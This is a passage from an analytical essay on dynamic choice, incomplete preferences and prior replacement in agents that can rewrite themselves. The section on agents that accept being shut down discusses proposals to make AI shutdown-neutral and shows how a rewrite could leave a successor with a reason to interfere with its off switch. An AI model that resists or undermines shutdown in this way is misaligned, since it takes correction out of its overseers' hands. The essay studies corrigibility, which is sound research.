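An agent that is going to change its mind can overlook this, plan around it, or carry out its original plan anyway. Lotito introduces the three approaches with Hammond's example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms her. Failing that, she would rather never take it than become an addict. But once she has started, she will prefer to continue.

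A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will follow it. She starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later, rules out the plans she would abandon and picks the best of the rest, so she never starts. A *resolute* chooser starts and then stops as planned, even though by then she would rather go on. Strotz described naive and sophisticated choice in 1955. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

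### The three choosers in the Allais tree

In the Allais tree, the agent that deducts 20% for uncertainty initially values the plan to gamble for $5 million at 0.096 and the plan to take the sure $1 million at 0.088. If it reaches the choice after the draw, it will prefer the sure $1 million. Naive and sophisticated agents would both end up taking the million, so McClennen adds an option at the start of a similar tree to tell them apart. Suppose the agent can swap its place in the draw for a ticket that pays $1 million with the same probability of 0.11, plus a small bonus whatever happens. An agent that takes the ticket has no later choice to make. The bonus raises the ticket's value to 0.089.

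The naive agent turns the ticket down because it plans to gamble, but if it reaches the choice, it takes the million. It then has the same prizes as the ticket offered but misses the bonus, so it is worse off however the draw turns out. The sophisticated agent uses backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and working back. It sees that entering the draw will really be worth 0.088, so it takes the ticket. The resolute agent enters the draw and gambles if it gets the chance.

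Now suppose someone offers each agent, before the draw, a rewrite that will make its successor gamble.

| Chooser | What it does without the rewrite | What it expects this to be worth | What it is really worth | Most it would pay for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters the draw, then takes the million | 0.096 | 0.088 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the ticket | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.007 |
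| Resolute | Enters the draw, then gambles | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0 |

The naive agent would benefit most from the rewrite but sees no need for it because, like the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues, it assumes that it will keep following its present plan. A designer who saw it refuse every rewrite might mistake it for a resolute agent.

The naive agent keeps its stored utility function but abandons its plan. The sophisticated agent also keeps its utility function, and it follows its plan, but only because it has already ruled out the plan it liked best. If it chooses the rewrite, it can follow that preferred plan, but its successor has a different decision rule or different preferences. The resolute agent keeps both its utility function and its original plan, but when it reaches the later choice, it acts against what it then prefers.

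McClennen identifies the principle that each type of chooser gives up. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The resolute agent gives up Hammond's condition 2, that an agent should treat the rest of a tree as a separate problem. The sophisticated agent gives up the principle that a plan is equally acceptable whether the agent carries it out step by step or all at once. It would choose the gamble if it could press a button at the start that made all its later choices for it. Rewriting itself can have the same effect, so a sophisticated agent that could do this without losing anything would never have to reject a plan because it expected to abandon it later.

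### McClennen's case for resolve

McClennen's argument starts from the disadvantages of the alternatives. A sophisticated agent must either settle for a plan it likes less or spend time, effort or money on binding itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards them. Similarly, a worker who keeps putting off saving can join a pension scheme that takes money from her pay and charges a penalty for withdrawals. The resolute agent gets its 0.096 without such arrangements. Judged by the preferences it has at the start, it does at least as well as the sophisticated agent in every tree, because it can also choose plans that the sophisticated agent rules out, knowing it would abandon them.

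McClennen also wants the later self to have a reason to follow the plan. Adrian Piper finds two such reasons in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*. The earlier and later selves may both see that breaking the resolution would leave them worse off, or they may both prefer keeping it to suffering inner conflict. For example, suppose a sophisticated agent pays 0.005 to bind itself and then gambles. A resolute agent also gambles but doesn't pay the fee, so its choice is better both before and after the draw.

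Gustafsson (2022) replies in *Money-Pump Arguments* that the later self does not face this comparison, because the agent has already saved the fee by the time it reaches the choice. It then chooses between a sure million, which it values at 1, and the gamble, which it values at about 0.87. The benefits of having made the plan do not give it a reason to carry the plan out. Gustafsson agrees with the philosopher Katie Steele that if an agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, choosing against them is irrational. Steele does not rely on Hammond's theorem to reject resolute choice. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Steele (2010) criticises Hammond's argument for the axioms of expected utility and formulates a related one in the style of a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

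Rabinowicz (2000) takes a similar position in *Money Pump with Foresight*. He accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be one. In his view, rationality applies to each action separately, so the advantages of a whole series of actions cannot make one of them rational.

Even if both objections are right, the resolute agent gets more, as judged by the preferences it had at the start. The disagreement is over whether those preferences should still count once the agent has others. This again raises Pettigrew's question about which self should be the judge, even though the agent's utility function has not changed.

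Piper argues that McClennen's view goes further than he admits, because it justifies keeping a resolution even when neither the earlier nor the later self gains by it. McClennen allows an agent to consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. An agent that acted on this could follow a plan it had never made, which is close to updateless choice.

### The toxin puzzle

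Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) tests how far resoluteness should go. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you ill for a day. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You do not have to drink it to get the money. Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon they will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking will only make them ill. Someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. Kavka rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

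Suppose the money is worth 1 and the illness is worth −0.01. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she will not drink, so she cannot intend to and gets 0. A resolute chooser intends to drink, collects the money and drinks, for a total of 0.99. A naive chooser does best. She sincerely intends to drink because she does not expect to change her mind, collects the money, then changes her mind and does not drink, for a total of 1. But if the billionaire instead paid based on a reliable prediction of whether she would drink, she would get nothing. A program whose code others can read is more likely to be in that position.

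David Gauthier and McClennen both conclude that drinking the toxin is rational. They think being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and a person whose deliberation leads her to drink gets 0.99 instead of 0. Many philosophers find this conclusion so counter-intuitive that they count it against the theory.

Michael Bratman defends a more limited kind of resoluteness. He thinks there is some rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He also thinks a planner should usually carry out her plan if, at its end, she would regret having abandoned it. Quinn's self-torturer, for example, will eventually regret it if he keeps turning up the current, so he should stop where he planned to.

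Bratman's test gives a different answer in the toxin puzzle. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin ends up rich and healthy, so she has nothing to regret. The Allais agent is also unlikely to regret taking a sure million. But the hyperbolic agent that took 100 on day 10 may well wish on day 12 that it had waited for 150. A fully resolute agent would protect both its plan to wait and its plan to gamble from its later self, while an agent that used Bratman's test to decide which plans to protect would protect only the plan to wait.

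In some more recent work, Bratman suggests that when it is rational to stick to a plan, it may also be rational for people to change their preferences to fit the plan, rather than act against them. This difference matters a great deal for an agent that can edit its own preferences.

### Inner commitment or changed preferences

McClennen usually describes a resolute agent as acting against its current preferences because of an inner commitment. Machina's agent takes the planned gamble willingly, because its preferences depend on how it reached the choice. Lotito treats the two models as substantially equivalent, since both agents carry out the original plan.

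Gustafsson rejects both. His objection to acting against one's preferences applies to the inner commitment. One could instead say that an agent cannot break a commitment once it has made one, but he finds this implausible because people can plainly depart from their plans. He also asks why an agent should care about the path it took. It may have had good reasons for making a plan, but if those reasons no longer apply, having made the plan is not a reason to follow it. If an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid losses, he thinks this suggests something was wrong with the original ones.

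In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed an intermediate approach, which he calls "wise choice". A wise chooser predicts its later preferences, as a sophisticated chooser does, but allows for the possibility that adopting a plan will change them. It then follows the plan unless it has a positive reason to depart from it. In the Allais tree, a wise chooser takes the ticket if it expects to want the sure million when it reaches the later choice. If it expects that having planned to gamble will make it prefer the gamble, it enters the draw. It never has to act against its preferences, but it gets the better result only if its preferences change to fit the plan.

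The two kinds of resoluteness lead to different behaviour in a program that can rewrite itself more than once. Suppose the agent has reached the choice and can now delete its resolution. If it still prefers the sure million, it has a reason to delete the resolution and, by its preferences at that moment, should be willing to pay up to about 0.13 to do so. The resolution will survive only if it also covers rewrites, so that the agent refuses to delete it despite wanting to. An agent with path-dependent preferences doesn't want to delete its resolution, because its preferences have changed, so it is the only one of the two that is reflectively stable at that point.

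### What the power to rewrite changes

A sophisticated agent that binds its successor faces the same problem. It could add the line "gamble if you reach the choice" to its program and leave its preferences alone. But its successor would prefer the million once it reached the choice, and could delete the line. To make the plan secure, the agent must either remove its successor's ability to delete the line or change the preferences that would lead it to do so. It could change the preferences by giving its successor ones like those of Machina's agent.

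Gustafsson points out that being able to bind oneself adds a branch to the decision tree, and that someone can charge for taking that branch. If the rewrite costs 0.003, the sophisticated agent buys it, because 0.096 − 0.003 = 0.093 is more than the 0.089 it would get from the ticket. If the rewrite costs 0.01, the agent takes the ticket. Rewriting therefore gives a sophisticated agent the results of resoluteness only if the rewrite costs little enough and, as with the hyperbolic agent, is available before the agent's preference changes.

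Whether the agent has kept its goals depends on when its preferences are compared with the original's. Before the draw, the original agent and its path-dependent successor rank the two plans the same way. After the draw, the successor prefers the gamble, while the original would have preferred the million. If a goal is a ranking of outcomes and gambles, no successor could keep the original agent's ranking at both times and also willingly carry out the original's plan.

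### Preferences with gaps

The agents discussed so far could compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman named Kay who cannot decide between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. She prefers neither, and would still prefer neither if the holiday were a day longer. If she were indifferent, the extra day would make her prefer the holiday. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it prefers neither and a small improvement to one does not change that. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

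Preferences like these can lead to a needless loss. Suppose Kay has booked the seven-day holiday. She can swap it for the painting course, and she can then swap the course for a six-day holiday. She has no preference against either swap, so she may make both and end up with six days when she could have kept seven. Gustafsson calls this the single-souring money pump. It does not reliably exploit her, because nothing compels her to make the second swap. But he thinks that a rational agent would never make both swaps, and that if every choice in a series is rational, the series must be too. He concludes that the gap in Kay's preferences is itself a problem.

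Kay prefers seven days to six, so she would have a reason to rewrite herself before the first swap if she could. She could fill the gap in her preferences by ranking the course above both holidays. She would then make the first swap and refuse the second. Petersen (2023) shows in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that she could instead keep the gap and change the way she chooses.

Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first sets aside any available plan that is worse than another. If several remain, it also avoids any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. When Kay holds the painting course, the rule requires her to refuse the six-day holiday because she could have had seven days. She never has to act against a preference, since she has none between the course and the shorter holiday. The rule uses her past options only to break ties, much as a wise chooser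 sticks to a plan when it has no positive reason to depart from it.

Petersen proves that the rule protects naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A naive agent that knows the whole decision tree never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another it preferred. This still holds when the tree includes chance events, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent that uses the rule is safe even without this condition. But a sophisticated agent that only rules out plans it would later prefer to abandon, and does not use the rule to break ties, can still suffer a needless loss. A resolute agent is safe because it chooses a good plan at the start and carries it out.

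Gustafsson objects that rationality could not require this kind of tie-breaking, because once Kay has given up the seven-day holiday, the fact that it was better than the six-day one no longer seems relevant to what she should do. This is a reasonable objection to calling Kay irrational if she takes the six-day holiday, but it does not show that there is anything wrong with building an agent that would refuse the six-day holiday. Such an agent follows its preferences wherever it has them and avoids the loss.

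### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps would rewrite itself to remove them. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that such an agent could be stable, but a colleague changed his mind. They treat the agent as a committee that acts only when all its members agree. In their example, the members are called David and John, and they have to share a pizza:

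| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, because both members do. It has a gap between anchovy and each of the others, because David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. Each member vetoes any swap that would leave him worse off.

Suppose that half the time the committee has a mushroom pizza and can swap it only for anchovy. The other half of the time it has anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. The committee has four possible policies:

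| Policy | Pizzas it ends up with | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Mushroom or anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Anchovy or pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Mushroom or pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The vetoes lead the committee to refuse both swaps, although David and John would both be better off if it accepted both. They therefore have a reason to sign a contract, before they know which pizza they will have, in which each gives up one veto. The committee will then act as if it ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, with no gap in the ranking.

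A simple exchange of vetoes does not always benefit both members. If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni comes twice as often as the chance to make the other swap, accepting both leaves David's average unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. For example, David might give up his veto with probability one half. The committee would then have anchovy as often as without the contract, and the only change would be that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Both members' averages would rise by 1/3.

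They argue that a contract like this is always possible when an agent prefers one option to another and has gaps between each of them and some third option. If no such trio exists, they show that a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. So they conclude that an agent with gaps is under pressure to become a utility maximiser. They present the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. For example, the committee members ignore the future when they veto a swap but think ahead when they sign the contract. The members must also agree about which swaps are likely to come up.

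The committee's inconsistent foresight is a serious weakness, because the benefit of the contract depends on it. If the committee compared whole policies in advance, it would reject "refuse both swaps", since "accept both" is better for both members. None of the other three policies is better than another for both David and John, so the committee has gaps between them, and no contract could improve on any of them for both members. A resolute committee could choose one of the three and carry it out, with no reason to rewrite itself. The example shows that an agent that follows the veto rule has a reason to change something, but it could change the rule and keep the gaps.

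In the comments on Petersen's post, Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the start. Once the committee has chosen to accept both swaps, it will act as if it preferred pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. Petersen answered that choosing an option does not show that the agent prefers it. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water, and next time it might.

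An agent may also discover options it had not considered when it made its plan. Suppose Kay takes the painting course and only then learns that she could swap it for a six-day holiday. If she remembers that she could have had seven days, Petersen's rule settles a choice between two options that she cannot compare. Petersen proves a limit on how often this can happen. If the agent can sort its options into groups and can compare options only within a group, the best options in each group always remain open to it, so it keeps some gaps in its preferences however many choices it makes.

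### Agents that accept being shut down

The dispute matters for the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2023 proposal to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states this problem as three requirements: people must be able to turn the agent off safely, the agent must not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and it must do its job well the rest of the time. The paper pairs each act with a human instruction to shut down or continue, and requires that preferences about acts and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

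In Thornley's proposal, the agent prefers one course of events to another only if both are the same length. Suppose it collects coins until someone shuts it down. It prefers a short run with 3 coins to a short run with 2, and a long run with 5 to a long run with 4. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one, so it has no reason to give up a coin to prolong its run. Indifference would not have the same effect. If the agent were indifferent between a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 5, it would prefer the long run to a short one with 2, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown whenever a short run would bring only 2 coins.

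If such an agent filled its gaps, its successor would prefer some long runs to short ones, or the reverse, and would have a reason to interfere with its off switch. Wentworth fears that something similar could happen even without a rewrite. The agent might choose at the start between a plan in which someone presses the switch and one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen agrees that his rule alone would not prevent this. Thornley's proposal adds requirements for choices involving chance, so that the agent does not mind changes in the probabilities of a short or long run.

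In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues try to train such agents directly in small grid worlds. An agent collects coins and can make the game last longer by stepping on a button. Their reward function reduces the agent's reward for repeatedly choosing games of the same length. They score each agent on "neutrality" and "usefulness". Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most any policy could expect to collect in a game of that length.

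These agents cannot rewrite themselves, so the experiments do not test whether they would stay neutral if they could. Suppose a neutral agent expects 3 coins in a short game and 5 in a long one. Someone offers it a rewrite that will make its successor choose the long game 99% of the time. If the agent compares gambles separately for each length, it has no reason to accept or refuse, because the rewrite changes only how likely each length is. Now suppose the rewrite also adds one coin in either game. The agent expects 4 coins instead of 3 in a short game and 6 instead of 5 in a long one, so it accepts, and its successor is no longer neutral. It would lose this reason to accept only if its successor's efforts to prolong the game cost more than the extra coin.

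## Replacing the prior

A rewrite can change what an agent does without changing its preferences or how it chooses, by changing its prior, the probabilities it starts from. When the ore robot reads "south" and digs there, it is conditioning on what it read, and its prior stays the same. If it instead raises its prior probability of northern ore from 0.6 to 0.9, it has replaced its prior, and it may have done so without any evidence.

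Suppose an agent thinks two states of the world are equally likely. Act *a* yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, while act *b* yields 6 in both. The agent values *a* at 5 and *b* at 6, so it chooses *b*. A rewrite then raises the agent's probability for the first state to 0.8. The successor values *a* at 8 and chooses it. Under the old prior, *a* is still worth only 5, so the rewrite lowers the expected value by 1.

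Suppose instead that the agent runs a test that is right 80% of the time. If the test points to the first state, conditioning raises that state's probability to 0.8, and the agent chooses *a*. If the test points to the second state, the agent chooses *b*. By the old prior, this plan is worth (8 + 6)/2 = 7, which is 1 more than choosing *b* without the test. An agent that replaces its prior without a test can also end up at 0.8 and choose *a*, but before the change it expected to lose by making it.

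### How a new prior can act like a new goal

Expected utility depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so multiplying a state's probability by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the utilities in that state by the same factor. Raising the first state's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies it by 1.6, and the second state's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.2, which multiplies it by 0.4. If the agent keeps its old prior and multiplies its utilities by these factors, *a* has utility 16 in the first state and 0 in the second, and *b* has utility 9.6 in the first and 2.4 in the second. The agent then values *a* at 8 and *b* at 6, as the successor with the new prior does.

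Giving both agents the test would not reveal which is which. If the test points to the second state, the agent with the new prior gives the two states equal probability and values *a* at 5 and *b* at 6. The agent with the new utilities gives the first state a probability of 0.2 and values *a* at 3.2 and *b* at 3.84. The ratio of *a* to *b* is the same for both agents, so both choose *b*. The two agents make the same choice for any evidence and any new prior, as long as the old prior did not give probability zero to something the new one allows.

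An observer can distinguish an agent that has a new prior from one that has only come to value large payments more, provided the agent's goals concern only the amounts it receives and not the state in which it receives them. For example, an act might pay 10 in the second state and 0 in the first. The agent that values large payments more will like this act as much as it likes *a*, whereas the agent with the new prior will value it at only 2. But many goals do depend on the state, as when a robot wants only northern ore.

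Protecting an agent's stored utility function is therefore not enough to protect its behavior. A realistic agent that also judges rewrites by its present prior would refuse the new prior unless it came with a benefit worth more than 1. It would also refuse a more accurate prior, because it has to judge that prior by the one it already has.

### The case for keeping the prior

One argument for conditioning uses a diachronic Dutch book, in which a bookmaker offers some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, sets out the bets in general form. Suppose that the agent has not yet run its test. By its prior, the first state would have a probability of 0.8 if the test pointed to it, but the agent's program will set the probability to 0.6 instead. A bookmaker who knows this can proceed as follows:

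1. Before the test, the agent pays 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if the first state obtains. The bookmaker promises a refund if the test points to the second state.
2. The agent also accepts an even bet that wins it 0.10 if the test points to the first state and loses it 0.10 otherwise.
3. If the test points to the first state, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 0.60.

The agent considers each deal fair when it makes it. If the test points to the first state, the agent loses 0.20 on the ticket and wins 0.10 on the even bet. If the test points to the second, it gets its refund and loses 0.10 on the even bet. Either way, it is 0.10 poorer. An agent that updates by conditioning would not sell the ticket for less than 0.80.

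The bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will change its probabilities. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher object that an agent that also knows this will foresee the loss and refuse the first bets. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them.

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) defend conditioning by appeal to accuracy rather than bets. Inaccuracy can be measured as the squared difference between the probability an agent gives to a state and the truth, which counts as 1 if the state obtains and 0 if it does not. Suppose the test points to the first state. By the old prior, an agent that moves to 0.8 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while one that moves to 0.6 has an expected inaccuracy of 0.20. Greaves and Wallace prove that no other way of responding to evidence has better expected accuracy than conditioning. Their result holds for every measure of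 accuracy by which an agent, whatever its probabilities, expects them to be at least as accurate as any others.

The expected accuracy in this proof is an expectation under the old prior, so an agent that started at 0.8 could use the same proof to show that it should condition from 0.8. The two arguments give an agent a reason to keep whatever prior it has, but no reason to think that prior is good.

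### Expecting to think differently

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1984) proposed that if an agent supposes it will later give a claim the probability *r*, it should give the claim the probability *r* on that supposition. Under this principle, called Reflection, the agent's present probability should equal the average of those it expects to have later, which Armstrong also required of an agent that is learning its goal. The agent with the test satisfies Reflection, because 0.5 is the average of 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that knows a rewrite will move it from 0.5 to 0.8 violates Reflection, and van Fraassen showed that a bookmaker can exploit such an agent with bets like those above.

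To satisfy Reflection, this agent would have to move to 0.8 before the rewrite, which seems absurd. Briggs collects similar counterexamples. In one, by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not start believing now that she can fly. In another, by William Talbott, a diner eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten. She should not lower her probability that she is having spaghetti tonight to 0.1 while she is eating it.

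Briggs accepts the Dutch book argument for conditioning but not the one for Reflection, because only failing to condition makes an agent incoherent. Briggs tests for incoherence by settling the bets in every possible world, including worlds where the agent's later beliefs are not what it expected and it would have turned some of the bets down. If the bets lose money in all of these worlds, the agent is incoherent. If they lose only in worlds where the agent would accept them, the agent is self-doubting, meaning that it suspects it is or will be incoherent. An agent that violates Reflection is self-doubting in this sense, and someone about to take LSQ has good reason to be.

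By this test, an agent that expects an intruder to replace its prior tomorrow is only self-doubting, and has good reason to keep the intruder out. An agent that plans to move from 0.5 to 0.8 without evidence is incoherent. Briggs allows that incoherence can be worth choosing, for instance if someone decides that the mind-expanding effects of LSQ outweigh its effect on her beliefs.

Briggs also shows how to correct for an expected mistake. If *D* is the average amount by which the later probability *r* will exceed what the evidence supports, the agent should now use *r* − *D* in place of *r*. For example, suppose a magician called Persi is going to tell you how a coin landed, and you know he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely. You are 90% sure that he knows how it landed. If he doesn't, he will guess and be right half the time. When he reports heads, the probability of heads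 is therefore 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, but you will put it at 1, so *D* is 0.05. If an agent is sure that it will update only by conditioning on truths, *D* is 0 and Reflection holds.

### When to defer to a successor

An agent that rewrites its prior also lets its successor act on the new one. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference in a way that fits this case. You defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather let the expert choose using their probabilities than choose using your own.

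Reflection is too strict by this standard. In one of their examples, you think two states are equally likely, and you know that the expert will give the first state a probability of 0.9 if it is the true state and 0.2 if it is not. If you learn that the expert's probability is 0.9, you can be certain of the first state, but Reflection requires you to give it a probability of only 0.9. Yet you should be happy to let this expert choose between *a* and *b*, because it will choose *a* in the first state and *b* in the second, for an average of 8.

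Dorst, in *Evidence*, proposes a weaker principle called Trust. In its simple form, if you learn that the expert gives a claim a probability of *at least* *t*, you should give it at least *t* too:

P(claim | expert's probability for the claim ≥ t) ≥ t

The full principle requires the same after you learn any further information. Learning the expert's exact probability for a claim can count against the claim, because that probability may be lower than you expected. But if the expert's confidence tends to be higher when the claim is true, learning only that the probability is above some threshold cannot count against it.

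Trust limits how far an agent can expect a successor's probabilities to move. If the agent now gives the first state a probability of 0.5, it can give at most 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 to the possibility that a successor it trusts will give that state 0.8 or more. It therefore cannot trust a successor that is certain to move to 0.8. Trust still allows some predictable movement. The expert in the last example will give the first state a probability of 0.55 on average, while the agent gives it 0.5.

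Dorst conjectured that Trust was equivalent to preferring the expert's probabilities for every decision. He and his colleagues later found a counterexample with three states and three possible experts. All three experts would accept a bet on which an agent that satisfied Trust would expect to lose 0.26. A stronger principle, Total Trust, applies the same condition to the expert's estimate of any quantity, and they prove that it is equivalent to preferring the expert in every decision. They also show that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book, a pair of decisions that guarantees a loss, against any agent that does not totally trust its later probabilities. No such pair exists for an agent that does, provided that the options offered do not depend on what those probabilities turn out to be.

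An agent may have a reason to defer to a successor on some decisions but not others. Suppose a successor will run the 80% test but overreact to the result, moving to 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.8 or 0.2. It will still choose correctly between *a* and *b*, so letting it choose is worth 7. But at 0.9 it will also accept a bet that wins 1 in the first state and loses 6 in the second. The original agent would value that bet at 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

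An agent can sometimes defer to another on a whole subject even if it wouldn't adopt the other's exact probabilities. In an example from *Local Trust*, hearing a forecaster, Alice, give rain a 75% chance would lead you to give it only 70%. You should still prefer letting Alice decide on a bet about rain to deciding without knowing her forecast, whatever the stakes. Hearing her forecast and then deciding for yourself would be better still. An agent that hands over to its successor can't do this unless it can write the correction into the successor's program.

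### Possibilities the prior left out

An agent can apply Trust only to claims it already understands, so it cannot use the principle to assess a successor that has thought of something new. Conditioning does not help either, because it only removes possibilities. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models an agent that discovers possibilities it had never considered. One example is Columbus, who could plan for losing ships or reaching India but not for finding an unknown continent.

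In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states. If it instead discovers a third act, there are eight, because each old state splits in two according to which consequence the new act would have.

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery does not change how the agent ranks gambles over familiar consequences, or how it chooses between acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that the agent must then keep the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose the ore robot gives the north a probability of 0.6 and the south 0.4, then discovers that the ore might lie under a lake. If it gives the lake 0.2, the other probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32. If it gives the lake 0.5, they fall to 0.3 and 0.2, and in both cases their ratio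 stays at 3 to 2.

The theory does not determine which of these priors the robot should adopt or what utility it should assign to a newly discovered consequence, although the utilities of familiar consequences stay the same. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not explain where the first prior comes from either.

The missing number can matter a great deal. If the robot has to dig at once, it will choose the lake when the lake's probability is above 0.375, because the north's is then lower. Under the old prior, there is no chance of ore under the lake, so this choice loses an expected utility of 0.6. Below 0.375, the robot digs in the north as before. The old robot can therefore approve of how its successor compares north and south, but not of any expected utility the successor gives up because the ore might be under the lake.

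The learner could approve of such a sacrifice in general terms if it expected to discover something. Karni and Vierø (2014) later modelled agents that assign a probability to discovering consequences they cannot yet imagine, and a utility to those consequences. Such an agent might want a successor that leaves some probability for surprises, but it could not check the probability that the successor assigns to a particular surprise.

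A discovery may also be evidence about the old possibilities. If ore under the lake means the robot's geological map was wrong, the robot may have to reconsider the ratio between north and south. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that rule out some old states. In an experiment, Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann found that people did not systematically depart from the original rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one.

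### Evidence the prior called nearly impossible

An agent can also have reason to doubt its prior when something happens that the prior made extremely unlikely. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes someone who is initially certain that a coin is fair. After 100 heads in a row, he still gives even odds on the next toss if he updates by conditioning. He could have avoided this by giving some probability to biased coins. But if the tosses instead alternated perfectly between heads and tails, he would become ever more confident that they were independent and fair. To be safe, he would have to think of every possible pattern in advance.

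Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, proposes a rule for replacing the prior in such cases. The agent has a threshold and a prior over priors, which gives a probability to each prior it might use. It starts with the most probable prior. When evidence arrives, the agent conditions as usual if its current prior gave that evidence a probability above the threshold. Otherwise, it conditions the prior over priors on the evidence and switches to whichever prior is now the most probable.

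Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to a coin being fair and 0.1 to it having two heads, and its threshold is 0.05. It starts by treating the coin as fair. Four heads in a row have a probability of 1/16 if the coin is fair, which is above the threshold, so the agent still gives the next toss even odds. A fifth head brings the probability down to 1/32, below the threshold. The agent now compares 0.9 × 1/32, about 0.03, with 0.1 × 1, and switches to treating the coin as two-headed. Its probability for another head rises from 0.5 to 1.

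Under this rule, the threshold and the prior over priors completely determine the new prior. But Weinstein, commenting on a prepublication version, points out that one can choose a prior over priors to produce almost any pattern of changing beliefs, and that the threshold can be anywhere below 1. Ortoleva's main requirement rules out certain cycles in how beliefs change. For example, if learning A would make an agent sure of B, and learning B would make it sure of A, the agent must have the same beliefs after learning either. This requirement excludes very little when the agent gives every possibility some probability.

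Whether the old agent could endorse the switch depends on the standard it uses. The switch is a mistake by the fair-coin prior. After five heads, the successor would pay up to 1 for a ticket that wins 1 if the next toss is heads, and the old agent thinks the ticket is worth 0.5. But the old agent gives five heads a probability of only 1/32, so its expected loss on this ticket, calculated before the tosses, is at most 0.5/32, or about 0.016.

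The ticket is worth about 0.89 after five heads under the prior over priors. If the ticket cost 0.70, an agent that used this standard would rather switch priors than keep the fair-coin prior. But it would object if its successor paid 0.95 for a ticket. It would rather have a successor that kept both hypotheses and updated their probabilities by ordinary conditioning. Ortoleva's agent therefore has no reason to keep its rule if it is able to calculate with its whole prior over priors.

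For agents that cannot do this, Weinstein proves a limit on the guaranteed loss from any Dutch book. The limit is the probability, under the original prior, that the agent will ever replace its prior, multiplied by the most it can win or lose on later bets. If that probability is 5% and the agent can never win or lose more than $100 afterwards, nobody can guarantee taking more than $5 from it. The agent's expected loss under the original prior has the same limit, so an agent might accept that loss to stay free to replace its prior. The limit does not cover what the agent could lose because its new prior is wrong.

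The agent also has to keep replacements rare. Every sequence of 100 tosses is extremely unlikely, so an agent that replaced its prior after any unlikely sequence would always replace it. In Weinstein's solution, the agent decides in advance which patterns will make it abandon its prior, and keeps their total probability small.

### Agents with a set of priors

Some agents hold a set of priors instead of committing to one. They calculate each option's expected utility under every prior in the set and judge the option by the lowest result. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why this can seem reasonable. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow. No single prior gives both preferences, because adding yellow to both bets adds the same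 probability to each.

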